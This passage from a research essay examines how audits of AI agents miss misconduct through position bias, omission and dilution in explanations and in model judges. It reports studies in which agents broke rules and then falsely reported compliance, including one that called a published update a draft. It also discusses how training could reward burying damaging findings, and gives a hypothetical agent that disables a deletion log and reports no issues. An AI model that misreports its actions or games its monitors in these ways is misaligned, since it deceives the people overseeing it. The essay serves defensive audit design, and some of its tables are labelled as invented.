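| Discloses the violation without justifying it | 24 | 13% |
| Leaves the violation out | 2 | 1% |

Agents disclosed the violation in 67 of the 178 reports (38%), but the models differed widely. Gemma 4 26B disclosed it in 1 of 20 cases and falsely reported compliance in 12, while Qwen 3.8 27B disclosed it in 9 of 10 and never falsely reported compliance. In one run, a gpt-oss-120b agent published a status update without the required sign-off, notifying thousands of subscribers, and then reported that the update was still a draft.

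The totals don't estimate how often agents in general misreport. Lee and colleagues drew the sample from tasks on which a model broke the rule only when urged to continue, and they took up to ten cases per model from each of two task versions. Models that rarely broke rules therefore contributed few reports. The judge's classifications were also somewhat uncertain. When it labelled 21 runs twice, it assigned the same report type both times in 18 of them.

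These results show misreporting but not deliberate placement, because the judge recorded what kind of account each report gave and not where the violation appeared. If anything, the results suggest that an agent willing to mislead has little need for late placement, because it can deny the violation. However, a denial contradicts the record, so a check for false statements can catch it, but no such check would catch an accurate sentence placed late. Stricter checks could therefore make late placement more attractive.

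Misreporting also depends on the situation. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), agents sometimes broke a rule after reading the fact that made the action forbidden. After these violations, Gemma 4 gave false reports in 5% of cases, gpt-oss in 7%, Qwen3.8 in 46% and Muse in 71%. The Gemma and gpt-oss rates are far below those in *Unfinished-Bench*. Forgetting seems to explain few of the false reports. Among agents that had asked for permission only after acting, seeing the true activity log just before writing lowered the rate of false reports from 80% to just 71%.

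### Whether anyone checks the record

According to Yang and colleagues, developers rarely follow every action an agent takes and often return only to read its report. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) had six agents run an invented supply chain and report on each step. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps, and a separate auditor model had to name that step.

| Model running the supply chain | Auditor correct from the agents' reports | Auditor correct from the raw documentation |
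|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 26.0% | 63.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.2% | 63.3% |

The auditor mostly repeated the suggestions in the agents' reports. In the GPT-4.1 mini cases where no agent had named the true step, the auditor found it 4.1% of the time when working from the reports and 60.3% when working from the documentation. Arslan then deleted the clause in which each agent named a suspected step but kept the agent's observations. This raised accuracy in those cases to 45.2%. But it lowered accuracy in cases where an agent's suggestion had been right, from 70.5% to 55.7%, so removing the writer's conclusions isn't always an improvement.

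*trajectory-judge* showed that judges cannot detect some errors without the record of what the agent did. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, found the same for agents that work with health records. When judges could also see the agent's actions and the system's responses, they flagged faulty runs 81 percentage points more often than correct ones, even when the error had not changed the final answer.

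Many audits do include a check of the record, however. Petri's judge, for example, reads the whole transcript. More importantly, a reader can find a late sentence without the record, because the sentence is in the explanation. Placing a finding late therefore hides it only if nobody reads the explanation carefully to the end.

Careful reading is hard to guarantee. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's steps missed small errors that had a large impact. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy.

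### Omission, dilution and separated caveats

A finding can also lose its effect on the verdict because the writer omits it, surrounds it with minor points, or separates a caveat from the claim it limits. The finding is easier to recover in some of these cases than in others.

| What happens to the finding | Is it still in the explanation? | Who can recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| It comes late | Yes | Anyone who rereads the explanation |
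| The writer omits it | No | Only someone with the record |
| It is one of many minor points | Yes | A reader who ranks the findings by seriousness |
| Its caveat is elsewhere | Yes, in two places | A reader who connects them |

A second judge may catch a late finding that the first one missed, as long as the two don't always miss the same ones. If the explanation omits a finding, neither judge will catch it without opening the record.

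A judge may miss an omission even when it has the full record. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note that was either complete or had a single error. The researchers measured how reliably a judge scored the flawed note below its correct counterpart, where 0.5 is chance. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when a fact was missing. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking each one against the note helped, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

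Omission is therefore the harder problem for an auditor, although it was rare in both studies of writers' conduct. The JANUS models had only six facts to cover, and the agents in *Unfinished-Bench* were reporting on the same task that had required the violation. Omission is probably more common with long records, and it can be unintentional. Smyth and colleagues found that in about two thirds of runs, agents left at least one required file entirely unread, so they couldn't report what it contained.

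The evidence on dilution is mixed. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) describes older experiments in which irrelevant details weakened the effect of relevant evidence on people's judgments. It also cites a 2004 study that did not find this effect when people updated their beliefs one item at a time. When Kumar and colleagues placed the true source among two to ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors a model judge caught fell by only 2 to 5 points. But ignoring an irrelevant document is probably easier than ranking one serious fault above nine minor ones.

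Writers can also bury important points without meaning to. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed two papers written by agents. They found the writing dense and had trouble telling what mattered.

A judge can identify a serious finding and still give it too little weight. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), an AI auditor correctly labelled one type of planted flaw as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but did not lower the score for it as far as its rubric required. The paper suggests having the model list its findings and then calculating the verdict from that list by a fixed rule. If any agent with a critical finding fails under that rule, neither the position of the finding nor the number of minor points around it can change the verdict.

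A caveat separated from its claim can pass a coverage check because it is still somewhere in the text. Fox and colleagues found a similar weakness in both of their fact-checking methods, which failed when a fact was missing from its main place in the note but mentioned elsewhere. Auditors should therefore check that each caveat appears next to its claim, especially since omitting caveats altogether changed some verdicts in the study of company filings.

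### Late placement as a product of training

A writer could learn to put damaging findings late without any intention to hide them. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn high scores, and the scores may come from a model judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the score of a response y to a prompt x as

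score = r(x, y) + B(y) + ε

where r is the true quality of the response, B is the effect of the judge's biases and ε is noise. Training raises the total score, so it can increase B without improving r. If a judge gives higher scores when a damaging finding comes late, that advantage becomes part of B.

Even a small score advantage for late placement could make it much more common. Training of this kind usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. If two kinds of explanation differ in score by Δ and are otherwise equivalent, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring kind by e^(Δ/β). Suppose late placement raises the score by 0.5 and β is also 0.5. The odds rise by a factor of about 2.7, so a writer that originally put the finding late in 30% of its explanations would do so in 54% after training.

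Whether training leads a writer to place a finding early or late depends on what it rewards. An agent rewarded when the judge approves of its conduct could drift towards placing a finding late. An explainer rewarded when the judge catches a planted finding would learn to put that finding early if the judge neglected late text.

Other habits of presentation have developed this way. *OPD Before RL* (2026) examined trained responses that claimed to be correct. When the judge regraded them with instructions not to reward such claims alone, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Yang and colleagues mention that a model trained to simulate software environments learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. Neither example involves the order of findings, so they make the drift plausible but don't show that it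 happens.

To look for it, a developer could save copies of the writer during training and have each copy explain the same records with planted findings. A comparison run would use scores averaged over several random orders of each explanation's sentences, so that the writer's chosen order could not affect its reward. Here are invented results, where 0 is the start of the explanation and 1 is the end:

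| Stage of training | Damaging finding, ordinary scores | Damaging finding, order-averaged scores | Harmless finding, ordinary scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Halfway | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| End | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The damaging finding moves later only when the order of findings can affect the writer's score, which suggests that the judge's position bias is the cause. A general change in style, such as longer introductions, is an unlikely explanation because the harmless finding stays where it was. The developer should repeat both training runs, since two runs can differ by chance, and check that the writer still includes the damaging finding as often as before. If the writer has started to omit it from some explanations, the average position describes only those that still include it.

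Intent is harder to establish. The developer could tell the trained writer that software will shuffle its sentences before anyone reads them, and see whether it still puts the damaging finding late. Late placement should persist if it is a fixed habit, but become less common if it is deliberate, because it no longer has any benefit. But training can also produce habits that depend on such cues, so a change in placement would justify examining the writer's reasoning but would not prove that it meant to hide anything.

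## Reducing position bias when the explanation is written

If an explainer neglects part of the record, an auditor can change the explainer's instructions, change how it works through the record, or retrain it. Adding a sentence to the prompt takes the least work.

### Telling the explainer where to look

Wan and colleagues told GPT-4o to pay special attention to the documents at the top, in the middle or at the bottom of the input, and measured how faithful its summaries were to the documents in each place. They used five collections of scientific papers and news stories. The instructions about the top and bottom generally made summaries more faithful to the documents there. The instruction about the middle did so in only two collections, and in one of those, the instruction about the bottom improved faithfulness to the middle documents even more.

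A focus prompt also requires the auditor to know which part the explainer neglects. Asking for equal attention avoids this problem, but newer tests suggest that it does little to reduce position bias. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarize 50 debates from the European Parliament. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on speaking-order bias in any of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

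Xu and colleagues found equal-attention prompts similarly unreliable for two open video models. One model's coverage became more even, but partly because it covered the beginning and end less. When Alessa and colleagues told Llama 3 8B not to leave out any portion of a product review, its summaries became more similar to the reviews overall, but the share of summaries that clearly favoured the beginning over the middle rose from 7.0% to 22.9%.

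Asking for a longer explanation may not help either. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, raising the requested length from four to six sentences per video increased the gap between the middle and the edges from 2.5 to 4.2 points.

Two smaller choices in the prompt did matter for InternVL3.5 14B. The researchers confirmed 96 sentences that described the wrong video when the instructions came after the videos, compared with 52 when they came before. The model also misread labels that started at zero, taking "video[1]" for the first video when it was the second. For videos in second position, numbering from one raised the share of summaries that best matched the right video by 14 percentage points. An auditor can easily do the same by putting the instructions before the record and numbering the steps from 1.

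### Whether newer models still need a remedy

A stronger model may reduce the problem without a special prompt. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document between five positions. In English, accuracy at the best and worst positions differed by 6.8 points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions per language, a gap of two points could easily be chance. However, DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 6.2 points in Arabic.

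Reasoning before answering also helped. On English multiple-choice questions, moving the correct option changed Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by up to 15.3 points when it answered directly, but by 5.1 when it reasoned step by step. Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length as nearly immune to position bias.

It therefore makes sense to try a current reasoning model before building anything more complicated. But an explainer has to decide what matters without a question telling it what to look for. None of these newer studies repeats Wan and colleagues' full comparison of remedies on a 2026 model, so the auditor still has to run the planted-finding test.

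### Summarizing in parts and merging

Another remedy is to have the model summarize each part of the record separately and then merge the summaries. Anthropic's monitoring of computer use similarly summarizes each interaction before producing any overview. Summarizing the parts separately puts each one at the beginning of a short prompt, but the model can still favour some summaries over others when it merges them.

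Wan and colleagues tested merging the summaries two at a time and all at once. They also had GPT-4o summarize the documents in different orders and combine the results, so that no document was always in the worst position. In all five collections, these methods all produced less faithful summaries than the ordinary prompt. Ordinary generation cost about $15, while the alternative methods together cost about $97. The researchers had not carefully tuned their prompts, so better prompts might improve the results.

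Ravaut and colleagues had more mixed results. They collected 225 long documents whose important content started at least 1,200 words in, and had models summarize them in blocks of about 1,500 words. Merging the block summaries clearly helped Mistral 7B, but with GPT-3.5 it did worse than a one-sentence instruction to attend to the middle. Merging worked well on scientific papers but seemed to harm summaries of other material, perhaps because papers already have clear sections.

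Cunningham and colleagues therefore split each debate into individual speeches. For each speech, the model filled in a form with a headline, the issues, the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and two or three quotations. In the one-step version, it merged the forms directly into a debate summary. In the two-step version, it first wrote separate overviews of the issues, positions, arguments and proposals, then merged those.

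To score a summary, another model reconstructed each speaker's contribution from it, and the researchers measured how close the reconstruction was in meaning to the original speech. They fitted a curve to the scores by speaking order. The coefficients of that curve imply these scores, where higher is better:

| Model and method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, whole debate at once | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
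| Claude Sonnet 4, one-step merging | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, two-step merging | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, whole debate at once | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, one-step merging | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5, two-step merging | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4, whole debate at once | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4, one-step merging | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4, two-step merging | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

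Two-step merging narrowed Sonnet's gap between the first and middle speakers from 29 points to 12, partly by representing the first speaker less well. One-step merging gave Phi-4, a small open model, a strong bias towards the last speaker. With two-step merging, its summaries covered the speakers evenly but still poorly, so an auditor should check how well the speakers are covered as well as the gap between them.

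The researchers did not move any speeches, so some of the original gap may reflect who tends to speak first. But every method summarized the same debates, so the comparison is good evidence that merging changed the pattern. Debates are also more like an agent's transcript than news or scientific papers are.

Wan and colleagues' results may differ because they scored the accuracy of the summary's sentences, while Cunningham and colleagues scored how much of each speaker's contribution survived. Merging could spread coverage more evenly and still introduce errors, because it involves more rewriting. The forms may also have helped, since the earlier studies merged ordinary prose.

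Giving each part of the source a fixed share of the output is less promising. Alessa and colleagues split each review into thirds and gave each third an equal share of the summary's length. With Llama 3 8B, the summaries' average similarity to the three thirds rose from 0.843 to 0.910, but the share of summaries that clearly favoured the beginning over the middle also rose, from 7.0% to 15.1%. They don't explain this second increase, but it may be because the opening of a review often introduces topics that come up again later, so a fuller summary resembles the opening more.

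Xu and colleagues gave the model all the videos in every prompt but asked for only one summary per call. Coverage at InternVL3.5 14B's weakest positions rose by 2.9 points with four videos but fell by 4.1 points with two. Separate calls may therefore help mainly when one answer would otherwise have to cover many items.

### Updating a running summary

An explainer can also read the record in order, revising one summary after each part. This needs little memory, but it usually replaces one position bias with another. In Wan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o tended either to keep its existing summary or to switch to the newest document. In three collections, no summary sentences came from the documents at some positions.

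*ConCise* (2026), a paper on systems that search for evidence in several rounds, explains that early facts get lost because a fact dropped in one rewrite can't return unless its source comes up again. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), 36.8% of the facts in a conversation survived three rounds of summarizing, equivalent to keeping about 72% per round. At that rate, a finding from the first block in a running summary of ten blocks would have a 5% chance of surviving the nine later rewrites.

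The facts that disappear are often the ones an audit needs. In the same experiment, 62.0% of general knowledge survived three rounds, but only 31.5% of facts about particular events did. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) similarly argues that summaries tend to drop exact values and exceptions first. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), the experimenters showed a coding agent ten facts once and then deleted the file containing them. Of the next 108 running summaries, 106 contained none of the facts. The other two came after an accidental search brought the facts back into view, and they were gone again one summary later.

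The simplest fix is to add new findings to a list without rewriting the earlier entries. This keeps early findings from being rewritten more often than late ones, though the list grows with the record. *You don't need long context* (2026) also recommends keeping the full history searchable, so that the model can look up details that are no longer in its prompt.

### Training methods from news summarization

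Before general-purpose language models took over summarization, researchers tried to train lead bias out of extractive summarizers, which score every sentence and copy the highest-scoring ones. In *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization*, Grenander, Dong and colleagues (2019) trained one such summarizer, BanditSum, on CNN and Daily Mail articles.

The researchers first measured how much the summarizer relied on sentence position by shuffling each article's sentences, reversing their order, or inserting a sentence from another article, either first or at a random position among the first three. The table shows how much wording the summaries shared with human-written ones (higher is better).

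| Test articles | Trained on ordinary articles | Trained on shuffled articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.85 | 30.88 |
| Shuffled | 26.18 | 29.70 |
| Reversed | 20.71 | 29.79 |
| Unrelated sentence first | 31.71 | 29.97 |
| Unrelated sentence among the first three | 31.11 | 30.09 |

Training on shuffled articles made the model almost insensitive to order, but lowered its score on ordinary news by three points. The researchers tried to keep both advantages by training first on shuffled articles and then on ordinary ones, with mixed results.

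Their other method was an auxiliary loss, a second penalty during training. For each sentence i they calculated its overlap r with the human summary, and turned the overlaps into target shares:

P(i) = r(i) / Σⱼ r(j)

The penalty grew as the model's own scores, also turned into shares, moved away from these targets. For example, if three sentences have overlaps of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a model that puts all its weight on the first is penalized for ignoring the other two. With the penalty, 65.1% of copied sentences came from the first three sentences of the source, down from 69.9%, and the summaries improved slightly overall.

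Xing, Xiao and Carenini (2021), in *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning*, tried to remove position information from the summarizer's internal representations of sentences. They trained a second network, the adversary, to predict from a sentence's representation which tenth of the article it came from. They then adjusted the summarizer so that it still chose good sentences but the adversary could do no better than an even guess across the ten positions. They alternated these steps with several adversaries, because with only one the summarizer encoded position in a new form.

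Both teams tested their methods on three groups of 100 articles, with key sentences that came early in the first group, near the middle of the range in the second, and late in the third. The best possible choice of sentences sets an upper limit for each group.

| Summarizer | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| BanditSum | 43.10 | 32.65 | 21.63 |
| BanditSum with auxiliary loss | 42.63 | 33.05 | 21.96 |
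| Best possible choice, Grenander and colleagues' articles | 50.52 | 47.92 | 42.21 |
| Xing and colleagues' basic model | 44.30 | 31.91 | 22.65 |
| Basic model with shuffled training | 42.69 | 31.91 | 22.99 |
| Basic model with adversarial training | 42.67 | 32.18 | 22.85 |
| Best possible choice, Xing and colleagues' articles | 49.51 | 47.02 | 43.81 |

The gains on late articles were tiny, and all the methods did worse on early ones. Adversarial training gained 0.20 points on late articles and lost 1.63 on early ones, while the auxiliary loss gained 0.33 and lost 0.47. Position is a useful clue in news, so a model that relies on it less makes more mistakes when the key content is at the beginning. Even with these methods, the summarizers reached only about half of the best possible score on late articles, so reducing their bias toward the opening did not enable them to identify important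 content later on.

Accepting a lower score to reduce position bias is more worthwhile if the model will also summarize other kinds of text. Adversarial training lowered the average score on CNN and Daily Mail articles from 32.27 to 32.18, but raised it from 10.32 to 10.61 on XSum, where the opening is less important. Removing position information from the input altogether raised the XSum score further, to 11.42, but lowered the CNN and Daily Mail score to 29.24.

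### What carries over to audits

Most auditors can't retrain their explainer, but those who can have newer methods to choose from. *AdvSumm* (2025) uses adversarial training to reduce stereotypes and political slant in summaries. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) transfers a model's abilities at favourable positions to unfavourable ones, and notes that training on specially made long texts takes a lot of computing. Other methods adjust a model's attention directly, which requires access to its internals. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) estimates how position affects each document in a prompt, without changing the attention weights. Correcting for this effect was not enough to make attention sorting, which reorders documents by the attention they receive, work in a single pass.

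Shuffling an audit record is also dangerous because it could put the opening of the payment details before the request for permission. Xing and colleagues criticised shuffling even for news, because it prevents a model from learning how sentences relate to each other. When Alessa and colleagues shuffled the sentences of reviews before Llama 3 8B summarized them, the share of summaries that changed the review's tone rose from 14.5% to 21.2%.

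Adversarial training could cause a similar problem, because an explainer that has lost all information about position can't tell whether the agent asked permission before or after it acted. An audit needs an explainer that uses position to work out the order of events but not to judge their importance. A developer could train for this with planted findings, moving whole episodes or padding the record so that serious and minor findings are equally common at every position. Either change would keep the steps in a sensible order.

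### A proposed format for audit explanations

The following format is a proposal. It combines the more successful parts of these remedies, but it is untested.

Software, rather than the explainer, divides the record into segments and gives the explainer every segment in full. The explainer must read every segment but doesn't have to report a set number of findings from each, so a routine segment may produce none and an eventful one may produce five. The software cuts between episodes where possible and overlaps neighbouring segments by a few steps. Every prompt begins with the agent's task and the rules it had to follow, so that the explainer can recognise violations in any segment.

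The explainer writes each finding as a separate entry and never rewrites it. An entry gives the step numbers, what happened, a short quotation, and any rule or caveat that affects how serious it is. The caveat matters because, in Lee and colleagues' experiments with company filings, even summaries that covered every chunk often changed the verdict. The quotation preserves the exact wording. In an example from *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026), a summary of the instruction "use type hints everywhere" lost the word "everywhere", while a field for direct quotations kept it. Software can also check that each quotation appears at the cited step.

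For the database job, part of the explanation might look like this:

| Steps | Finding | Quotation | Rule or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–8 | The agent asked permission before opening payment details | "May I open the payments table?" | The company required permission |
| 52–55 | The agent switched off the deletion log, made a large deletion and switched the log back on | "SET deletion_log = OFF" | The database required a log entry for every deletion |
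| 60 | The agent reported that the job went without problems | "Completed with no issues" | The report does not mention steps 52–55 |

The last finding depends on two parts of the record, which could fall in different segments. The explainer therefore makes a final pass over all the entries, searching the record as needed, and adds a new entry for each finding that requires a comparison. It can group the entries by theme, such as permissions, safeguards and statements to the user, much as Cunningham and colleagues did with issues and arguments. It does not merge the existing entries into prose.

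The explanation ends with a list of what the explainer did not read, such as "Steps 34 to 36: the tool returned only the first page." Software compiles this list from the tool log. The explainer should not write it, because agents in OverclaimBench gave misleading accounts of most of their incomplete reviews. The list shows only whether text reached the explainer, so it can't show whether the explainer overlooked something in the text it received.

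Explaining the record in segments takes moderately more tokens than a single pass. Suppose the software cuts a 300,000-token record into ten segments. Each prompt adds 2,000 tokens of rules and instructions, the overlaps add 27,000 in total, and the final pass reads 12,000. The explainer would then read about 359,000 tokens, or 20% more than in a single pass. Searches in the final pass would add to this. Explaining the entire record in five different orders would take at least 1.5 million tokens.

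### Testing the format

The tester can reuse the 40 database jobs, with the deletion log switched off at step 10, 31 or 53, and compare three kinds of explanation from the same model, all with the same length limit. The first is ordinary prose written in a single pass. The second uses the list of findings but is still written in a single pass, which shows how much the list helps on its own. The third uses the full format. Each format needs 600 explanations, five for each of the 120 versions of the jobs.

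Here are invented results for the share that clearly report the event:

| Format | Step 10 | Step 31 | Step 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 90% | 70% | 67% |
| List of findings, single pass | 91% | 77% | 75% |
| Full format | 91% | 88% | 86% |

The gap between step 10 and step 53 falls from 23 points to 5, and early coverage does not fall. If the gap had narrowed because early coverage fell to 67%, the format would have made the audit worse. The tester should calculate the change in the gap separately for each job. If the change averages 18 points with a standard deviation of 30 across the jobs, the 95% interval for the average runs from about 9 to 27.

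Position bias could reappear inside each segment, so the tester should also place the event at the beginning, middle and end of a segment. Some versions should put the refused deletion in one segment and the switching off in the next, and others should contain a violation that is visible only when the explainer compares distant steps. If the explainer misses more of these cases with the full format than with ordinary prose, splitting the record has made it harder for the explainer to understand.

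Testing clean records is equally important, because the explainer now looks for problems ten times instead of once. If it invents a problem in 3% of clean segments and these errors are independent, about 26% of clean ten-segment records will have at least one false finding. The tester should count these errors and check whether the final pass catches them.

The tester can check the list of unread steps by cutting some tool results short and seeing whether the list names exactly the missing steps. If the full format passes these tests but does no better than the single-pass list, the auditor can leave out the segments and avoid the extra reading.

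## Reducing position bias when the explanation is judged

An auditor who can't change the explainer can still change how the judge reads the explanation. The judge can read the findings in several orders, assess each finding alone, or check the explanation against a list of facts taken from the record. Only the list can reveal what the explanation leaves out, because the other two methods use only the findings it contains.

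### Averaging over several orders

The auditor gives the judge the same findings in several orders, each in a separate session, and averages the probabilities of misconduct that it reports. (The swap test is the simplest case, with two candidates in two orders.) For the four findings in the database job, four orders are enough to put each finding in each place once. Here are invented results:

| Order of the findings | Place of the log | Probability of misconduct |
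|---|---|---|
| Backup, merging, report, log | Fourth | 46% |
| Merging, log, backup, report | Second | 56% |
| Log, report, merging, backup | First | 70% |
| Report, backup, log, merging | Third | 44% |

The judge's four estimates of the probability of misconduct average 54%. Relative to that average, the estimate is 16 points higher when the finding about the log comes first, 2 higher when it comes second, 10 lower when it comes third and 8 lower when it comes fourth. The finding appears in each position once, so these effects cancel out in the average. The explainer's own order puts the log third, and a judge that read only that version would estimate 44% and pass the agent. Averaging also keeps information that a vote would lose, because with a cut-off of 50% the four estimates would split two to two.

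Averaging evens out the weights without making the judge stricter. In the invented audit chain, the judge flagged 95% of the early findings that reached it and 85% of the late ones. If averaging brought both rates to about 90%, the gap would close, but the rate for early findings would fall by as much as the rate for late ones rose.

The usual way to choose the orders is rotation, which moves the first finding to the end, then the next, and so on. Rotation puts every finding in every place, but it keeps most neighbouring findings in the same sequence. In three of the four rotations of the explainer's order, the careful merging comes before the log. If the judge is more forgiving about the log after reading about the merging, rotation preserves some of that leniency. In the table's orders, by contrast, each finding comes before each other finding exactly half the time.

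Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, compared such balanced orders with rotation on seven open models. When Qwen3.8-27B answered questions with six options, 13.5% of the variance caused by order remained after averaging over six rotations, and 5.2% after six balanced orders. When five judges each compared four answers, 6.0% to 10.8% remained after rotation and 3.3% to 7.7% after balanced orders. Balanced orders take as many readings as rotation when the number of items is even, and twice as many when it is odd.

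These experiments reordered rival answers rather than findings about one agent. The gain in accuracy was also small: across the seven models, balanced orders were right 0.69 percentage points more often than rotation, a difference that missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Averaging brings a verdict closer to the judge's average verdict, which can be wrong. In Xu and colleagues' study of rubrics, balanced orders did better than repeated readings in 8 of 12 comparisons, mostly for judges with a strong position bias.

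### When findings depend on one another

Reordering the findings can do harm when their original order helps the judge understand them. For example, the agent's report that the job went without problems looks damaging only to a judge that has already read about the deletion log. Step numbers let the judge connect the two findings in whichever order they appear, but it may not do so.

Suppose one sentence of the explanation gives the rule about logging deletions and another says that the logging was switched off. The judge puts the probability of misconduct at 80% when the rule comes first. When the rule comes second, the judge has already classified the event as maintenance and puts the probability at 30%. Balanced orders put the rule first half the time, so the average is 55%. A single reading with the rule first would have given a better estimate.

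Bounite and Iklassov therefore limit reordering to evidence that has no natural order, and exclude conversation turns and free text. When some sentences in an explanation depend on each other, an auditor can often join them into one block and reorder the blocks instead. The list format proposed for explanations already groups sentences this way, since it keeps each rule or caveat in the same entry as its finding. An explanation that is a single chain of events is better left in its original order.

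### What disagreement between orders tells the auditor

A judge that changes its verdict between orders may only be inconsistent, so the auditor first needs to know how often its verdict changes when the order stays the same. Bounite and Iklassov measured both kinds of change. They gave seven judges 98 actions that agents had proposed and asked whether to allow each one, block it or refer it to the user. The judges read packets containing a policy, the conversation and the proposed action, with these parts in different orders. Two random orders led to different decisions for 3% to 47% of the actions, depending on the judge. Decisions from two readings of an identical packet differed at most 2.8% of the time.

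They then accepted a decision only if the judge gave it in three different orders. Two such evaluations of the same action contradicted each other in at most 2% of cases, but the judges failed to reach a decision in 5% to 65%. An auditor who sent every undecided case to a person would need 50 human reviews per 1,000 audits with the most stable judge and 650 with the least stable. Accepting a majority of three left at most 10% undecided, but contradictions rose to between 2% and 28%.

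A model can change its verdict often when the order is reversed without consistently preferring early or late text. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reversing the order of the parties and their arguments in legal disputes changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 18.1% of its results. It chose the first party in 43.5% of trials, which is not significantly different from half, so a fixed correction for first place would not have made it consistent.

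The pattern of disagreement can suggest its cause. In the table above, the probability depends on where the log appears, which points to position bias. If the probability had instead been high whenever the rule came before the event, the judge would probably be missing the connection between them, and the auditor should join the sentences that state them.

Agreement across orders is harder to interpret. Yuan and Yuan prove that the total order effect equals the average disagreement among the chosen orders plus the order effect left in their average. An auditor who checks consistency only across rotations will therefore miss any order effect that remains after averaging over them. A judge can also give the same verdict in every order because it gives a finding too little weight wherever it appears, or because the explanation omits the finding.

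If the aim is only to stop a writer from choosing a favourable order, software can sort the findings by a fixed rule and the judge can read them once. This takes one reading instead of three, but the auditor never learns which verdicts depend on order. In Bounite and Iklassov's experiment, the decision from one fixed order differed from the most common decision across other orders for 2% to 48% of the actions.

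### Judging each part alone

A judge that sees one finding at a time can't give it less weight for coming after another. Wan and colleagues tested a similar approach to checking the faithfulness of summaries on eight human-labelled datasets. GPT-4o either read all the source documents at once or compared each summary sentence with each document separately. The researchers combined the separate answers by taking the maximum, which accepts a sentence if any document supports it; the minimum, which requires support from every document; or the mean.

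| How GPT-4o checked the summary | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| All documents at once | 64.1% |
| Separate documents, maximum | 63.3% |
| Separate documents, mean | 59.9% |
| Separate documents, minimum | 57.8% |

Guessing would score 50%, so none of these is very accurate. But checking each document separately and taking the maximum lowered accuracy by less than one point, and the result can't depend on document order. The table understates the difference between using the maximum and the mean, because three of the collections had only one document per summary. In the other five, the maximum averaged 61.0% and the mean 55.5%.

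Wan and colleagues tested how much order matters when GPT-4o reads all the documents at once. They moved the documents most similar to the summary to the beginning, middle or end. Compared with the original order, accuracy changed by an average of 3.2 points with these documents at the beginning, 3.8 in the middle and 3.0 at the end. By these figures, from the researchers' table, placing them at the end made the least difference, although the researchers write that the beginning did.

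Those averages ignore the direction of the change. On MultiNews, for example, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 60.0% when the important documents came first. Across the five collections in this test, average accuracy was slightly lower with the important documents in the middle (61.7%) than at the beginning (63.3%) or the end (63.1%).

To apply the method to an audit, the auditor gives the judge one finding per prompt, along with the agent's task and the rules it had to follow. The judge scores how serious the finding is, and software combines the scores. However, the judge may need to see related findings in the same prompt. For example, opening the payment details looks like misconduct if the judge can't see the earlier request for permission, and several small deletions may matter only together.

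### Choosing between the maximum and the mean

Taking the maximum makes a faithfulness check more lenient, because one supporting document is enough to accept a sentence, but it makes a misconduct audit stricter, because one serious finding is enough to fail the agent. We therefore can't use Wan and colleagues' accuracy figures to decide whether an audit should use the maximum. A better reason to use it is that good conduct elsewhere doesn't undo a serious violation.

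Suppose a judge scores ten findings from 0 to 10 for seriousness, and the agent fails if the overall score is 5 or higher. One finding, that the agent switched off the log, scores 9, and the other nine score 1 each. The agent would fail if the overall score were the maximum, 9, but pass if it were the mean, 1.8. Ten more routine findings would lower the mean to 1.4 and leave the maximum at 9, so a writer could hide a serious finding by adding harmless ones if the judge used the mean.

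The maximum is more vulnerable to false alarms. If the judge wrongly scores 2% of harmless findings at 5 or above, and these errors are independent, 18% of clean explanations with ten findings will fail, as will 55% of those with forty. The auditor can reduce these failures by having a second judge use the record to check each finding that would fail the agent. If the second judge wrongly upholds one false alarm in five, the rate for ten findings drops to about 4%.

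In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), a study of corruption in simulated institutions, judges read each transcript in segments, and a run counts as a failure if any segment does, which is equivalent to taking the maximum. The stated reason for not using the share of bad segments is that it depends on how software cuts the text.

A compromise is to combine the probabilities from the separate parts. *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) does this when deciding whether a paper meets a criterion:

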